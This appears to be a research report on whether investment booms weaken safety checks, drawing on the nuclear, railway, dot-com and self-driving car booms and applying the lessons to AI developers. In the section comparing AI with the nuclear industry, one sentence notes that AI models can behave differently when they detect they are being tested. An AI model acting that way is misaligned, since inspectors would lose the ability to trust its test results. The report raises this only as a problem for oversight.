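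Even informed investors may not act on what they know. Jann (2015) models traders who are evaluated over short periods and trade on what they know only if they expect the price to adjust soon, so the price can fail to reflect information for a while and then adjust all at once. If this applies to AI companies, several funds could know of a weakness in a developer's safeguards while its share price stayed the same, because each fund doubted that the others would act.

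A crowd of investors might therefore research revenue intensively and safety hardly at all. This inference goes beyond what Froot and colleagues argued, and it assumes that safety facts take longer than revenue to affect prices. The effect could reverse if a regulator or a few large customers began to demand test results, because those results would then affect revenue sooner and even impatient investors would want to study them.

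Private companies have no daily share price, but each funding round sets a new one. A fund that hopes for a higher valuation next year has reason to study whatever next year's lead investor will study. Long fund lives should weaken this incentive, because a fund can last long enough for slow-moving facts to come out. Brander, Amit and Antweiler (2002), in *Venture-Capital Syndication*, note that venture funds often have a fixed time horizon, but also that a venture capitalist typically runs several funds. A firm that wants to raise its next fund may need to show good valuations before the current one ends, so its real horizon may be shorter than the life of the fund.

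Hellmann and colleagues found that venture firms' AI tools look for similar signs of a promising start-up, such as new hires, web traffic, product launches and activity by software developers. None of these shows whether a product is dangerous. Firms also reported that slower investors miss deals, and this pressure leaves less time for unusual questions. This is weak evidence of investigative herding, since the firms may use the same data only because it is cheap and easy to get. The tools also mostly help firms find and sort start-ups, and partners still make the final decision.

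An investor's research records would help distinguish investigative herding from a cascade. In a cascade with costly evidence, later investors have done little research, while investors in investigative herding have done a lot, but on the same questions as everyone else. Longer evaluation periods should lead investors in investigative herding to study a wider range of questions, but would give those in a cascade no new reason to check.

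### When the most you can lose is your stake

A venture fund can normally lose only the money it puts into a company, while a success may return many times that amount. Investing can therefore make financial sense even when the investor thinks the company will probably fail.

Suppose a fund pays $50 million for a tenth of an AI developer. If the developer succeeds, it will be worth $5 billion and the fund's share will be worth $500 million. Otherwise the fund gets nothing. On average, the investment breaks even if the chance of success is 10%, so a partner who thinks failure is 80% likely would still calculate an expected payoff of $100 million, twice what the fund paid.

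Suppose the developer can follow a careful plan or a fast one. An accident would destroy the company and cause $50 billion of harm to other people.

| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of an accident | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected value of the fund's share | $100 million | $125 million |
| Expected harm to other people | $50 million | $500 million |

The fast plan gains the fund $25 million on average and all the shareholders together $250 million, but it raises the expected harm to other people by $450 million. The fund loses the same $50 million whether the company fails without harming anyone or causes a disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect the fund's expected gain. Even if a court ordered the company to compensate the victims in full, the shareholders would not normally have to cover what the company could not pay.

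An accident might also hurt the fund's other investments, especially if it owned shares in several AI companies. That gives the fund some reason for caution, but in this example an accident would have to reduce the value of those other investments by almost $2.8 billion to cancel out the gain from the fast plan. A very large investor might lose that much, but most venture funds would not.

A hundred funds could each make this calculation alone and all invest, so none of this requires imitation. Other investors' choices matter directly when their money improves the company's chances. This effect may be important for AI developers because computing costs so much, although Bikhchandani and Sharma set such effects aside as unimportant to herding in financial markets. If Felix's money bought computing that raised the developer's chance of success from 8% to 15%, Erin would have a good reason to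 invest after him, even if she learned nothing about the company's quality from his decision.

One could tell this motive from a cascade by asking investors what odds they give the company. Carol invests because she thinks success is more likely than failure, but a fund attracted by a one-sided payoff may think the opposite. The fund would also respond to a change in what it could lose. For example, if investors had to help compensate the victims of an accident, the fund might prefer the careful plan or stay out, even if it had learned nothing new about the company.

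### Leaving the check to the lead investor

When several funds share a round, each also has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. Suppose five funds hold equal shares in a company, and a check that costs $600,000 would save the group $2 million on average. Each fund would gain only $400,000, so none would pay for the check alone. If one fund held half of the group's shares, it would gain $1 million, so it would pay for the check and the others would benefit without paying. This is free-riding, and it helps explain why the lead investor does most of the checking. *Venture Capital Syndication* (2004), a review of research on shared deals, warned that incentive problems of this general kind were likely to be acute in deals with several investors.

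Sharing a deal can also improve diligence, because a partner may notice what the lead investor missed. If two investors each have a 60% chance of finding a serious fault and search independently, the chance that both miss it is 16%. If the second investor only reads the first one's report, the chance that both miss it is 40%, the same as with one investor.

Brander and colleagues tested whether venture capitalists share deals mainly to get such second opinions. In their model, a lead investor turns down a clearly bad company and funds a clearly good one alone. It brings in a partner only when the evidence is mixed, because the partner takes part of the profit. If second opinions were the main reason for sharing, shared deals should on average earn less than solo deals. If partners mainly helped run the company, for example by finding customers, shared deals should earn more.

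Brander and colleagues found that shared deals in Canadian data earned significantly more than deals with a single investor. They concluded that partners' help with management seemed to matter more than their second opinions, though both could play a part. A company with obviously good prospects might also attract several funds more easily, which would produce a similar pattern. Either way, a long list of investors is poor evidence that many people have inspected a company. The study also doesn't show that partners free-ride, since it measured financial returns and not who checked what.

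*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed venture capitalists, who rated selecting deals as more important than finding them or helping companies afterwards. Such investors might be reluctant to leave the choice to somebody else. But they were rating their work in general, and they might still rely on the lead investor when they join a round late.

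Partners in a deal may also monitor one another. *Peer Monitoring, Syndication, and the Dynamics of Venture Capital Interactions* (Bayar, Chemmanur and Tian, 2020) offers a theory of shared deals in which two investors can each help an entrepreneur in their own area of expertise. Monitoring could reduce free-riding, but it is unlikely to improve a safety check unless at least one partner knows enough about safety to see that the other has done it badly.

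Free-riding can look like a cascade because the followers don't check in either case. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the followers would want a check if others shared the cost. Bob would not in the costly version of the cascade example, but the five funds would each pay $120,000 towards the $600,000 check if they could agree to split it.

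## What happened to safety checks when utilities rushed into nuclear power?

American electricity companies ordered five nuclear reactors in the three years from 1962 to 1964, and 75 in the next four. This boom is a closer match for AI than most because any of those reactors could have harmed people who had no part in buying it. It differs from AI investment in that the buyers were utilities that would run the reactors themselves, and a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to approve each plant before anyone could build it.

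### From caution to a rush

In the 1950s most utilities had little interest in nuclear power. Their managers had succeeded by making small, steady improvements to coal plants, and reactors were expensive and unproven. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an industry that strongly disliked risk. Only a few of the roughly seventy utilities large enough to buy a big nuclear plant responded to the AEC's early encouragement.

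In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. Under this "turnkey" contract, the company would obtain the licences, build the plant and absorb any extra cost, so in theory the utility would only have to turn a key. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could compete with coal. Its main rival, Westinghouse, made similar offers, and together they sold about a dozen turnkey plants by mid-1966.

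Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, estimated that General Electric and Westinghouse lost about $1.08 billion on turnkey plants that cost the utilities $1.25 billion, though they call these figures educated guesses at best. General Electric stopped offering turnkey plants in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Utilities then had to bear the risk of cost overruns, and they ordered more reactors than ever.

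| Year | Reactors ordered | Nuclear share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | – |
| 1964 | 0 | – |
| 1965 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 21 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 16 | 47% |
| 1969 | 8 | – |

The order numbers come from Montgomery and Quirk, and the shares come from Walker. Walker's order counts differ from theirs by one reactor in 1966 and 1968. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies, called the surge the "great bandwagon market". A second wave of orders peaked at 38 in 1972. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered.

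### What the buyers relied on

General Electric set Oyster Creek's price to win customers, so it was a poor guide to what a plant would cost to build. Yet utilities appear to have based their early cost estimates on the turnkey prices, according to Montgomery and Quirk, even though only one of the roughly thirty reactors ordered in 1967 came with a turnkey contract.

The utility at Oyster Creek only had to decide whether $66 million was a good price. Later utilities needed to know whether anyone could build a plant for that sum, and the first purchase gave them no evidence about that. Bob has the same problem in the cascade example when he treats Ann's purchase as evidence on a question she never examined. The first plants without turnkey contracts came into service six to eight years later and cost two to three times the turnkey prices.

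Operating records were just as scarce. When the boom began, the reactors in service produced about 200 megawatts or less, while manufacturers were selling plants of 500, then 800, then more than 1,000. They scaled up the components on paper, as had seemed to work for coal, instead of waiting to see how smaller plants performed. Walker reports that the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants by the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969.

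In *Innovation Pathway Study*, a 2016 report for the US Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues calculated that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale plants started up. That is about 136 times the capacity of Oyster Creek. Roughly half the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply lessons from a first plant to a second.

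The reaction to an order by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company in coal country, is the clearest sign that utilities learned from one another's choices. In 1966 TVA announced plans for two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each. Because TVA could buy coal unusually cheaply, its preference for nuclear power gave other utilities good reason to think that nuclear power must be very cheap. Walker judges that this order affected the market even more than Oyster Creek had, and many analysts treated it as conclusive. But TVA, like other utilities, had no operating record of large plants to rely on. General Electric had projected the savings from size by extrapolating from much smaller reactors, and a utility that followed TVA was largely relying on those projections indirectly.

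Some people warned the buyers. Sporn told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the Oyster Creek bid reflected unusually fierce competition between the two manufacturers, and that its cost figures came from extrapolation rather than experience. The head of the National Coal Association, who had an obvious interest in saying so, also argued that turnkey prices made nuclear power look cheaper than it was.

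Most utilities would probably have bought reactors even without following one another. Montgomery and Quirk point out that a reactor protected a utility against rising coal prices, and that the cost of building coal plants was rising by 15% or more a year. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on their investment, so an expensive plant with cheap fuel could raise profits. Demand for electricity was doubling every ten years, and coal smoke was becoming a political problem. All of this was public, so seventy utilities could have responded to it separately.

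Utilities also did not rush in as soon as Oyster Creek was announced. They announced only two nuclear units in 1964 and six in 1965, and in the meantime they heard that construction of two earlier large plants was going well. Labour costs rose most steeply after 1966, so even a careful buyer would probably have underestimated the final cost.

Imitation probably added to the rush, since TVA's choice seems to have changed minds, but the order figures don't measure how much. Estimating that would require utilities' own records of why they decided to buy and whether they would have bought without TVA's example.

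### How the safety review fell behind

Few utilities could judge a reactor's safety themselves. Gillespie and colleagues found that only about a tenth of utilities with nuclear plants acted as their own engineer or construction manager. The manufacturers designed the reactors and their safety systems, and the AEC decided whether the designs were good enough.

Utilities could also be overconfident when they weren't following others. In December 1962, well before the rush, Consolidated Edison applied to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor in Queens, New York. About five million people lived or worked within five miles of the site. The chairman, Harland Forbes, said the company's experience with a smaller reactor up the Hudson had convinced him that it could safely build one in Queens, or even in Times Square. If utilities already took safety largely on trust, imitation can't have removed much of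 their own checking, and the checks that a boom could damage were mostly the AEC's.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, according to Walker, so each staff member had nearly five times as many cases. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 12 months for applications filed in 1966 to 38 months for those filed in 1970, by Montgomery and Quirk's count. Some of that time went on queuing and some on harder questions about bigger plants, so the longer wait doesn't show whether reviews became more or less careful.

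A change in procedure is clearer evidence of reduced checking. At the start of the boom, three bodies examined each application: the AEC's staff, an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made up of outside experts, and a licensing board that held a public hearing. In 1965 the AEC, expecting many more applications, asked a panel how to simplify the process. Most of the panel's members worked for or advised nuclear companies. They argued that a third technical review contributed nothing to safety, and the AEC then told the boards to skip it for uncontested applications. The change removed an independent assessment because of the expected volume of orders, at a time when reactors were getting larger and less familiar. The panel may still have been right that the third review found little.

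The advisory committee soon raised a more serious doubt, this time about the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor. Engineers had counted on it to hold in radioactive material after even a severe accident. But a larger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment in proportion. In the summer of 1966, while reviewing two large plants, the committee concluded that if a core lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, molten fuel might break through the shell.

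The committee decided to approve both plants with better emergency cooling and to send the AEC a letter calling for more research and for designs that could survive a meltdown. When the AEC's commissioners saw the draft, they asked the committee to hold it back. Walker writes that they feared public misunderstanding and harm to the industry, and that the AEC worried long licensing procedures would disrupt the boom. The committee agreed to hold the letter back, over the protests of some members.

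A task force studied the question instead. Six of its twelve members came from industry. In its October 1967 report, the task force acknowledged that a meltdown could breach the containment, but expressed confidence that emergency cooling would prevent one. The AEC published the report with a press release that mentioned neither point.

Confidence in emergency cooling rested on calculations and small experiments. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to try the cooling systems under realistic conditions, but the project ran years late because of poor management by the contractor, a change of purpose, strict quality rules and tight budgets. Manufacturers thought much of the safety research unnecessary and resisted paying for more of it. Federal budget officials asked why the AEC needed more money for safety research when it was licensing so many reactors it had judged safe.

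At the end of 1970, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and switched on the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model had a single cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, so a real reactor might have done much better. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how emergency cooling would perform. Regulators were reviewing more than fifty plant applications at the time.

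The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet until it had studied them, but the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules on emergency cooling, which limited how hot the metal around the fuel could get in an accident. Walker concludes that the AEC acted quickly mainly for political reasons, since waiting for better test data would have made more technical sense. That December, a licensing board refused to clear a new reactor north of New York City because the board still knew too little about emergency cooling.

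Independent reviewers won some arguments during the boom. In 1965 the advisory committee warned that the steel vessel around the core might fail in larger plants. Manufacturers dismissed the idea, but the AEC drew up stricter guidelines for building and inspecting the vessels, and the engineers' professional society later adopted a number of them. By 1968 the committee saw substantial progress. The AEC's staff had agreed with the committee that vessel failure was an urgent problem, though they did not agree that meltdowns were.

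### Would the checks have been weak anyway?

Several causes other than imitation could explain the weak checking. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million. *Nuclear Power* (Bradley, 2026) cites a study from the same year that estimated an accident at a fairly small reactor could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Compensation at the limit would have covered 8% of that damage, and neither the owner nor its investors would have had to pay the rest. A liability cap like this increases the hazard externality by law.

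Bradley, writing for an institute that favours free markets, also argues that electricity price regulation worked like insurance, because utilities could recover the cost of a failed experiment from their customers. Gillespie and colleagues treat the liability cap as a subsidy. They report estimates that by 2005 the cap had been worth at least as much as everything the AEC spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though they stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

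The AEC also had a conflict of interest, since the law required it both to promote and to regulate nuclear power. Its chairman estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. An agency with no stake in the industry's growth might have published the committee's letter.

All these conditions already existed in the late 1950s, when utilities were still avoiding nuclear power, so they can't by themselves explain why orders jumped in 1966. But they help explain why neither the buyers nor the AEC checked more carefully once the orders arrived. Presidents Johnson and Nixon also limited federal hiring, which left the AEC short of reviewers. The AEC also moved research money from existing reactors to a new type that it hoped would produce its own fuel.

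The AEC would have been just as overloaded if each utility had independently decided to order the same reactors. The nuclear boom is therefore good evidence that a surge of investment can overwhelm safety review, but much weaker evidence that imitation was to blame.

### How utilities began to inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of water. The accident resulted largely from how people ran the equipment, whereas the previous decade's arguments had been about whether it would work.

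It also showed utilities that one company's mistake could hurt them all. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), written for Congress, described all reactors as "hostage, in a sense, to the poorest performing units", because public acceptance depended on every one of them. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined.

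INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. They watch operators at work, examine training and maintenance, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The visitors from other utilities know what a well-run control room looks like, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

The utilities' chief executives meet once a year and hear how one another's plants have scored. An executive whose plant scored poorly has to face the people best able to judge that result. In the earlier example, Erin made a bad investment because she was afraid of being wrong alone. The same fear of standing out pushes these executives towards better practice, because an inspector has checked what the others are doing.

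Poor INPO grades can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns, and it considers the grades when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, each has a direct interest in how carefully the others operate. However, this insurance covers the utilities' own losses, while compensation for the public comes under the Price-Anderson system. Tying premiums to grades therefore helps protect the public only because the precautions that prevent losses to the utilities also tend to prevent harm to outsiders.

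American reactors became much more reliable, producing about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Bradley, who is sceptical of most nuclear policy, credits collaboration among utilities with improving both safety and reliability. But output is an indirect measure of safety, and other things changed besides INPO. The NRC imposed new safety rules after the accident, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners a stronger reason to keep plants running. The improvement was also slow. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment still listed poor quality control, uneven reliability and operating mishaps among the industry's problems, and suggested suspending the licences of utilities that could not improve.

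Critics object that INPO keeps its plant reports and grades secret. The NRC can see the reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed it to withhold them from a campaign group that requested them. INPO's defenders say that staff speak more freely when their words won't be published. That may well be true, but neither people who live near a plant nor investors outside the industry can tell whether the plant's grade is good or whether the utility has acted on a bad one.

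### What AI shares with the nuclear industry

AI developers face some of the same shared risk that brought utilities together, because a serious accident at one company could turn the public and governments against all of them. There are also few enough frontier developers that their chief executives could easily meet in one room.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to cooperation on safety in AI than it was in nuclear power. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territory, so a utility lost no customers by helping a neighbour run its reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one might gain from a rival's accident. They may also regard details of their models and security as trade secrets, which would make it harder to let a competitor's engineers inspect them.

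INPO was also backed by a regulator, the NRC, which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975 and had no duty to promote the industry. The NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored warnings. No US agency has comparable power to license frontier models, and frontier developers do not share a mutual insurer that could charge careless members more.

Nuclear inspectors also had an easier task than people who check AI models. Most American reactors worked on similar principles and ran for decades, so a team could recognise good practice at one plant and look for it at the next. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Developers can copy each other's safety procedures without anyone knowing whether those procedures work on the next model.

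The utilities set up INPO only after they learned from an accident how much they could lose. AI developers would have to agree to a similar body after a less serious incident, or before any incident occurs.

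## What do the railway, dot-com and self-driving booms show?

In the nuclear boom, a federal agency had to approve the safety of each plant. Investors in Britain's railways, in internet companies and in self-driving cars relied more on forecasts, famous names and one another. Historians know a fair amount about how these investors judged their chances of profit, but much less about whether any of them checked for safety risks.

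### Britain's Railway Mania

From 1844 to 1846 Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new railway, when Britain had about 2,500 miles in service. Nearly all the money came from private individuals. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts their spending in 1847 at £44 million, close to the national government's entire budget of about £50 million. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*.

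A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell their land. Committees of both houses heard witnesses for and against each line, and opponents, often rival railways, paid experts to attack the promoters' figures. From the 1830s, committees also had to report whether a line's revenue would cover its upkeep and leave a profit. Parliament mainly wanted to protect landowners from a company that might dig up an estate, decide the line would be unprofitable and leave the excavated earth behind.

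Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to forecast revenue. They usually counted coach passengers on nearby roads for two weeks and assumed that twice as many people would travel by train. The method worked remarkably well for lines planned in the 1830s, though partly by luck. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow line in early 1843, there were 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid about 35% less per mile and their journeys were 20% shorter, so the errors largely cancelled out.

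In the 1840s the method failed because companies were planning so many lines at once. Suppose 1,000 people a week travel by coach between two cities, and three companies each propose a railway that could carry them. Each company's traffic taker counts the same 1,000 people and doubles the number. The three forecasts add up to 6,000 passengers a week, but the method predicts only 2,000 for the whole route. Committees often asked traffic takers whether they had considered competing proposals, and they usually said no. Odlyzko calculates that revenue on the new lines was at least a third below forecast, and thinks the gap would probably have exceeded half if companies had built every line Parliament authorised.

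Estimates of building costs were wrong too. The promoters of the lines that became the East Anglian Railway told Parliament that construction would cost £8,786 a mile and that the lines would earn £1,070 a mile each year. Construction cost £18,342 a mile, and the railway still earned only £687 a mile in 1855.

In 1846, the House of Commons had more than twice as many railway proposals to consider as the year before, and it stopped requiring committees to report on their expected traffic and profit. The committee that proposed the change said these inquiries took a lot of time and brought the public little benefit. A lawyer named Scott, writing for promoters that spring, gave another reason, which was that "the undoubted readiness of capitalists to invest their money" had practically settled the question. Scott was treating investors' enthusiasm as a substitute for evidence, while investors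 thought Parliament was examining that evidence for them. By the 1847 session, traffic takers had disappeared from the hearings.

The Atomic Energy Commission cut back its reviews for a similar reason during the nuclear boom. But ending the traffic inquiries can't have been the main cause of the railway crash, because many of the worst investments had already passed them. Of the roughly 4,000 miles that opened between 1845 and 1850, only 136 belonged to lines that Parliament authorised after 1846.

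### Were railway investors copying one another?

At the height of the boom, many investors judged a railway by its supporters. Each new company published the names of a "provisional committee" of distinguished supporters. One prospectus for the Manchester and Southampton Railway listed 67 names. A month later another listed 101, with two earls at the top and no details of expected traffic. In late 1845 a legal writer advised readers to investigate a company's attorney and committee, and to ask about traffic only if the railway was abroad. Some members of Parliament and Fellows of the Royal Society sold the use of their names.

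This is good evidence that investors relied on one another's apparent judgement. But the lists also had practical uses, such as winning over landowners, and an investor could value a well-connected committee without assuming its members had studied the traffic.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen the crash coming with simple arithmetic. The network they had in mind would have needed about £60 million of revenue a year by around 1850, ten times the 1845 figure and more than a tenth of the national income. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Even prominent critics such as *The Times* and the *Economist* missed the problem. They warned that railways would drain money from other businesses, but did not deny that the new lines would be profitable, so their warnings may have encouraged people to buy.

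Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges the investors less harshly. He compared established railways with 22 large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Based on current dividends, railway shares looked significantly too expensive in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for dividend growth over the next two years, the overpricing disappeared. When he extended this to six years, the shares looked too expensive in 41 of the weeks. He concludes that investors predicted the near future well and priced railways sensibly on that basis, but could not foresee the later decline.

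These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Campbell mostly studied railways that were already paying dividends, while Odlyzko's arithmetic covers the whole planned network. Some companies also kept dividends high by counting revenue from new track before the shares that funded it qualified for dividends. An investor could therefore predict next year's dividend correctly and still know little about whether the expansion would be profitable.

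Neither analysis measures how many investors changed their minds because others had bought. But inexperience is a poor explanation for the mania. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors in the records, and found that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

Shareholders bore most of the loss. Charlotte Brontë, for example, owned railway shares that had once reached £120 but were worth £20 by late 1849. Passengers still had the railways, but the historians Harford (2025) consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* viewed this outcome less favourably than popular accounts do. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the process was wasteful, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network.

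The law was slow to give investors better information. Chakravorti describes the modern prospectus as a correction to the railway manias, but Gerner-Beuerle (2016) points out in *Regulatory Reform and Financial Development* that Parliament removed the duty to register a prospectus, along with compulsory audits, in amendments of 1847 and 1856, and restored neither until 1900. The *Companies Act 1907* required a company that issued no prospectus to file a statement in its place before allotting shares.

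Government inspectors were responsible for physical safety on the railways. In 1846 one of them approved an iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester. It broke under a train the following May, killing five people. The collapse is usually blamed on the design of the girders, not on pressure from shareholders.

### Get big fast

In the late 1990s many internet companies adopted the same plan, known as "get big fast". They spent heavily to attract customers and accepted losses, expecting profits once they were large enough for their costs to fall. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999. Toys "R" Us took in that much in a single day, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. Yet for a time eToys had a higher stock market value.

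*Like Sheep to the Slaughter*, a chapter of the book *Buy, Lie, and Sell High*, reports that after Amazon gained an 18-month lead over traditional retailers, venture capitalists and founders looked for the same opportunity in every other kind of product. The chapter also describes backers and underwriters urging founders to move fast, though many founders needed little urging. This is some evidence that investors pressed for speed, but the aim was to win customers, and the chapter does not link the pressure to weaker safety checks.

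Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, explain the pattern with a herding model in which a cascade of belief in getting big fast may have led investors to put too much money into too few companies. They drew on an archive of business plans from the period. Nearly half of the dot-com start-ups survived for at least five years, a rate at least as high as in other new industries, according to the University of Maryland. Survival did not depend on whether a company had raised venture capital. If the money had bought the decisive advantage that getting big fast was supposed to bring, funded companies should have survived more often.

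Companies may also have chosen the same plan without imitating anyone. If only one online toy shop can dominate the market, each shop has a reason to spend heavily even if it thinks the total spending is foolish. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models such investment booms as contests for a few dominant positions.

Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) model businesses that learn about a new technology by watching competitors invest. Their model produces a slow boom and a sudden crash, much like those of the dot-com era. Imitation is therefore a plausible cause of that cycle, but a race between companies that ended in disappointing revenue could have produced a similar pattern.

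### A growth rate that few people checked

Meanwhile, telecoms companies were laying fibre-optic cable across the United States, which Odlyzko estimates cost around $100 billion. Many people justified the expense by saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, which owned a large internet network, made the claim for years, and a US Commerce Department report repeated it in 1998.

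Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.5 in a year and nearly 25,000 in four years, compared with 16 in four years if it doubles annually. A builder who relied on the faster rate could therefore expect more than a thousand times as much traffic after four years as one who relied on the slower rate. In 1998 Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman estimated that traffic was growing at roughly the slower rate, after a short period of much faster growth in 1995 and 1996.

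Many people who repeated the figure were probably relying on the same few sources, though each seemed to add support for it. A government report gave investors no new evidence if its writers had not measured the traffic, even though it may have looked like an independent assessment. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. Shareholders and lenders across the industry lost heavily, but later internet companies could use the surplus cable cheaply.

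### Do hot markets fund worse companies?

An investment boom can fund useful attempts even if many of the companies fail. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested this in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*. They identified 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and tracked each one until the end of 2010.

One study compared companies first funded in busy quarters with companies first funded in quiet ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of funding activity raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. Among companies that later went public, the same change raised the value at listing by about $54 million. Successful companies from busy quarters also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

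Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original companies, because carelessness alone should have increased failures without improving the successes. The same investors changed what they funded as the market heated up, so the result doesn't come only from newcomers. But the benefit was concentrated among experienced investors. Less experienced ones had more failures in hot markets without clearly larger successes, which is closer to what careless imitation would produce.

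Promising but risky inventions might attract the money, rather than the money causing investors to take more risk. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds and university endowments often group them with venture funds as one type of investment. When buyouts do well, start-ups can therefore receive more money for reasons unrelated to new inventions. Start-up funding linked to buyout fundraising in this way had an even larger effect on risk. The method works only if buyout fundraising doesn't itself predict a period of riskier inventions, which is plausible but hard to prove.

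*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews evidence that booms affect which start-ups get funded and on what terms, regardless of the opportunities available. In separate work on the risk that later funding dries up, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that extremely new technologies may need a hot market to survive their first years.

Some investments made during booms turn out very well, which is a serious argument against treating every boom as a mistake. In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia paid $12.5 million for a stake in Google, when larger search engines already existed. The stake was worth $4 billion in 2005. Another venture firm, Bessemer, had passed up the chance to meet the founders. A policy that made investors wait for strong evidence would probably have prevented some very good investments as well as bad ones.

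The argument works best when the investor bears the losses from a failed experiment. Bankruptcy rates and share values don't show whether a company injured anyone. In these data, a riskier company has more variable financial results, but its product isn't necessarily more dangerous.

Investors may also supervise experiments less when they make many of them. From 2006 Amazon rented out computing power, so software start-ups no longer had to buy as much equipment before testing an idea. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Michael Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared the kinds of start-up that benefited most with others, before and after this change. They found that investors increasingly used a "spray and pray" approach, giving small sums and little oversight to many start-ups and dropping more of them after early results.

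Limited oversight can be sensible here. If a $200,000 test can show whether customers want a product, a board seat may not be worth an investor's time until the results arrive. But the test has to reveal the fault that matters. A few weeks of sales can show whether people want an app without revealing a rare and dangerous fault, which may not appear until many more people use it. Ewens and colleagues also found that the approach shifted funding from more complex technologies to ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply. Training a frontier AI model is expensive, so their result applies more directly to small AI start-ups than to the largest developers.

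### Two documented failures of diligence

Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million with false claims about its machines. The family of Betsy DeVos, a former US education secretary, invested $100 million. The manager who handled that investment testified at the 2021 trial of Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. She said she had relied on a favourable report with the logo of the drug company Pfizer and thought Pfizer had written it, but it was written by Theranos. A Pfizer scientist had reviewed Theranos years earlier and advised against working with it. The manager also said the family had been careful not to upset Holmes, because investors who asked too much might not be invited to invest again.

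Theranos's investors relied on an outside check that did not exist, and competition for a place in the deal discouraged them from finding this out. The missing check also put patients at risk, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 shows that long diligence can fail too. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, lost $275 million. It said it had spent about eight months on diligence, reviewing audited accounts and interviewing people who knew the company, including other investors. Temasek could learn from those interviews what other investors believed, but not whether customers' money was still there.

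### Self-driving cars

General Motors agreed to buy the self-driving start-up Cruise in March 2016, reportedly for about $1 billion. Uber bought the self-driving truck company Otto that August. In February 2017 Ford promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI, and a month later Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips for driver assistance. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted about $80 billion of investment in the field from August 2014 to June 2017.

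Deals this close together are consistent with imitation, but the carmakers may also have acted independently, since they could all see that machine vision was improving and had reason to fear losing customers to driverless taxis.

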